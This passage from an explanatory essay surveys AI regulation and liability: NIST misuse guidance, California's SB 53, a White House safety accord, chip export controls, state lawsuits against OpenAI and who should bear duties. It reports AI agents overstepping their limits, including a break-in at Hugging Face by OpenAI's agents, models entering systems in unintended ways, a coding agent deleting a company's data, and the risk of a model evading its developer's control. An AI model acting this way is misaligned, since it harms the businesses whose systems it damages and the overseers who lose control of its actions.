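4. Measure the risk of releasing it.
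5. Reduce that risk before release.
6. Watch for misuse and respond to it.
7. Publish how the company does all this.

The NIST draft covers only the marginal risk of deliberate misuse, and a footnote excludes accidental harm. This makes the guidance more precise, but a developer could follow all of it and still release an agent that attacks strangers without being told to. NIST refers developers to its other guidance for the remaining risks.

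In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a set of comments from the research organisation GovAI, Schuett, Williams and colleagues welcomed NIST's first draft but thought it too vague about which models it covered. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the size and training criteria, but it was unclear which of these performed well enough at dangerous tasks to be covered. They suggested listing examples of models that were and weren't covered, and extending parts of the guidance to specialised biological models.

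Schuett and colleagues also objected to NIST's advice on deciding whether to release a model. NIST had suggested comparing estimates of risk with a limit on acceptable risk, but nobody can yet estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe very well. Schuett and colleagues preferred letting developers use limits based on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. They also asked for advice on monitoring agents and for more attention to companies that adapt other companies' models.

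The second draft addresses some of these criticisms. It describes the roles of eight groups, from cloud companies and app stores to governments and the public. But it keeps the definition from Biden's order and still leaves out narrow models, although NIST acknowledges that people can misuse many of them too.

Voluntary guidance can have legal effects. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that courts and insurers might expect a careful company to show that it had made reasonable use of NIST's general framework for AI risk. If so, a developer that ignored the framework would not be breaking any rule, but could find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

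### California's SB 53

Some states have passed their own AI laws, as there is little binding federal law. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

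These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. A company that breaks the law can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute materially to the harm in one of three ways:

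- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 therefore covers both misuse and accidents, but only very large ones. It also uses a form of marginal risk, since information from a model does not count if much the same information is publicly available from a source other than an AI model.

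The law mainly requires openness. Each company writes its own plan, and the state can punish it for breaking the plan but not simply for writing a weak one. Publishing the plans still has some value, because outsiders can compare them and criticise the weak ones.

### The White House Accord

The latest federal measure is a promise. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

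1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor makes an independent assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of it.

The first layer covers misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. It also covers models that hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways, as several of the signatories' models had recently done. The Accord therefore addresses accidents more directly than NIST's draft.

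The Accord initially had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

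Trump called the Accord "morally binding", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Accord creates no legal duties or penalties, though its text allows that Congress or regulators might later turn the measures into law. An auditor can find faults that a company has missed or chosen to ignore, but each company hires its own auditor, and the public will learn little unless someone publishes the results.

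### Why export law controls chips better than models

Export control is the oldest body of law on dual-use goods. Its licences depend on an identifiable seller and buyer, and on an item that officials can stop at the border.

Export law usually exempts publicly available software. The exemption makes sense for models whose weights anyone can download, because they have no particular buyer and cross borders in minutes, so requiring a licence for later copies would achieve little. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule to control the weights of the most advanced closed models. Even this rule, the strictest American export control on models, exempted published weights, which are the hardest to withdraw. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

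Governments have concentrated on controlling chips. The Centre for Future Generations explains that data, algorithms and models are easy to share, while the computing power for training is physical and easier to trace. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of the best machines for producing chips, followed with their own restrictions in 2023.

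Chips are dual-use too, and officials can learn little from a single one. The Centre for Future Generations points out that several American universities own between 100 and 300 advanced chips for ordinary research. The danger depends on how many chips someone gathers and what they do with them, and an export licence cannot monitor either after the sale. The Centre describes proposals for chips that report their location or can be switched off remotely, but these features were not yet available in 2024.

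A company can also get computing power without importing chips, by renting them in another country and using them over the internet. A government that wants to close this gap has to control access to data centres as well as chip sales.

Controls on chips may slow a rival state that wants to train or run models at scale. They do little to stop a fraudster who downloads a finished model, which can be very cheap to run. They also do little to prevent accidents, because a licensed buyer can be as careless as anyone else.

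### One harm, several legal claims

Courts decide who pays for harm that regulators fail to prevent. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, alleging that it called its products safe when they were harmful. They say that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide.

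The claims rest largely on consumer-protection law, which concerns how a company treats its customers and what it tells them. A state that bases its claim on a company's false statement about safety does not have to establish whether the software or its user was at fault for a death.

Florida, which had sued in June, made broader claims. Its ten counts include negligence and strict liability for a defective design and for failure to warn, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm from a defective product even without proof that it was careless. In the complaint, the state's Attorney General describes ChatGPT as a dangerous product that makes harmful information readily available, including tips on mass murder.

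The same chatbot conversations can support different legal claims against different parties. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that one example the suit highlights is the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a deadly shooting at Florida State University. A prosecutor would treat the shooting as the gunman's crime and the chatbot as a tool he misused. Florida's civil suit treats the conversations as evidence of a defective product. If OpenAI had advertised the chatbot as safe, the conversations could also support a claim of deception.

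A company can likewise blame the user. Florida's suit also cites Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT's design was dangerous. That November, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that his "misuse" had contributed to it, saying he had broken its terms of use and got around its safety measures.

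A ladder maker can forbid customers to stand on the top step and still foresee that they will. Similarly, OpenAI's terms do not settle whether the company should have expected a distressed teenager to use the chatbot as he did. A court can also divide responsibility, for example by finding that a product was defective and that the user ignored a clear warning.

OpenAI responded to the eight states' lawsuit by saying that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Its response did not blame users. The states have yet to prove their allegations in court.

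The suits also cover accidents in which no customer could be at fault. They cite the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI said it was reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

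*Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas seeks $10,000 per violation and a court order to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work. A consumer-protection suit could thus impose some of the same restrictions as a licensing law, although a judge may have much less technical expertise than a regulator.

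These cases also give voluntary promises some force. Bernard and Hendrix note that the complaints mention OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. A company that promised audits under the White House Accord and then neglected them might face a similar claim.

US law is unsettled on whether a chatbot is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over its app's design, but not over the ideas the app expressed. EU law is clearer, because a revised product-liability directive, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, expressly includes software. Under the directive, a maker's liability may be reduced if the injured person was also at fault, but not merely because a third party contributed to the injury. If a defect in a chatbot helped a criminal injure someone, the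 maker could not escape liability just by blaming the criminal.

### Who should carry the duties?

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an organisation should take responsibility for a risk when it has the information and ability to act on it, especially if it has much more of both than others in the supply chain. This resembles an older idea in law and economics that liability should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

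The PocketOS deletion shows how responsibility could be divided. Anthropic could train its model to check before deleting anything. Cursor, which built the coding tool, could make it ask for permission. Railway could limit what each key can do, and only PocketOS could search its own files for forgotten keys. Each company could have prevented the accident, so a rule that held only one responsible would give the others less reason to be careful.

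People who favor putting most duties on developers point out that developers know the model best. NIST's draft concentrates on developers for this reason, and because their early measures can protect every product built on the model. Having 800 companies separately test whether the same model can help with biological weapons would be wasteful, and most of them would lack the expertise.

A developer doesn't know every setting in which people will use its model. If it had to pay for all the harm the model caused, it might make the model refuse a nurse who asks about an overdose. It might also stop publishing weights, since it could not supervise what people did with them. Schuett and colleagues recommend treating developers of open models differently. That could mean lighter duties, because many of these developers are small, or stricter duties before release, because they cannot withdraw a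 model afterwards.

The deployer, the business that uses a model in its work, knows the setting. A hospital can find out whether a chatbot's advice suits its patients, and it can keep an agent out of the pharmacy system. This is a good reason to make deployers responsible for permissions, backups and staff training. A deployer can do much less about a hidden flaw in the model, especially if the developer tells it little, so it matters that the EU requires developers to inform companies further down the supply chain.

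Users are the obvious people to punish for misuse, since fraud and hacking are already crimes whatever tools the criminal uses, and punishing criminals doesn't restrict honest users. But the police have to find the criminals first, and the hackers in the autumn attacks may be in another country or work for its government. A fraudster who is caught may have already spent the money. Punishment also does little to prevent honest mistakes, although users should still be held responsible for carelessness, such as filing a brief without checking its citations.

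Others, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, would rely more on defences throughout society, such as email scanners. NIST's draft notes that existing protections, such as controls on physical dual-use materials, may affect the real risk much more than the model does. It also suggests that governments strengthen society's ability to withstand misuse. These defences work even when nobody knows which model an attacker used. But possible victims bear part of the cost, and a small business or a pensioner may not be able to pay it.

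How much to rely on each group depends on the harm. Defences outside the model can prevent much of the fraud, because a bank can delay a suspicious transfer no matter which chatbot wrote the scam letter. The case for placing duties on developers before they release a model is much stronger for epidemics, which could spread before a vaccine was ready. For accidents with agents, the most useful duties would often fall on the businesses that decide which systems an agent can access.
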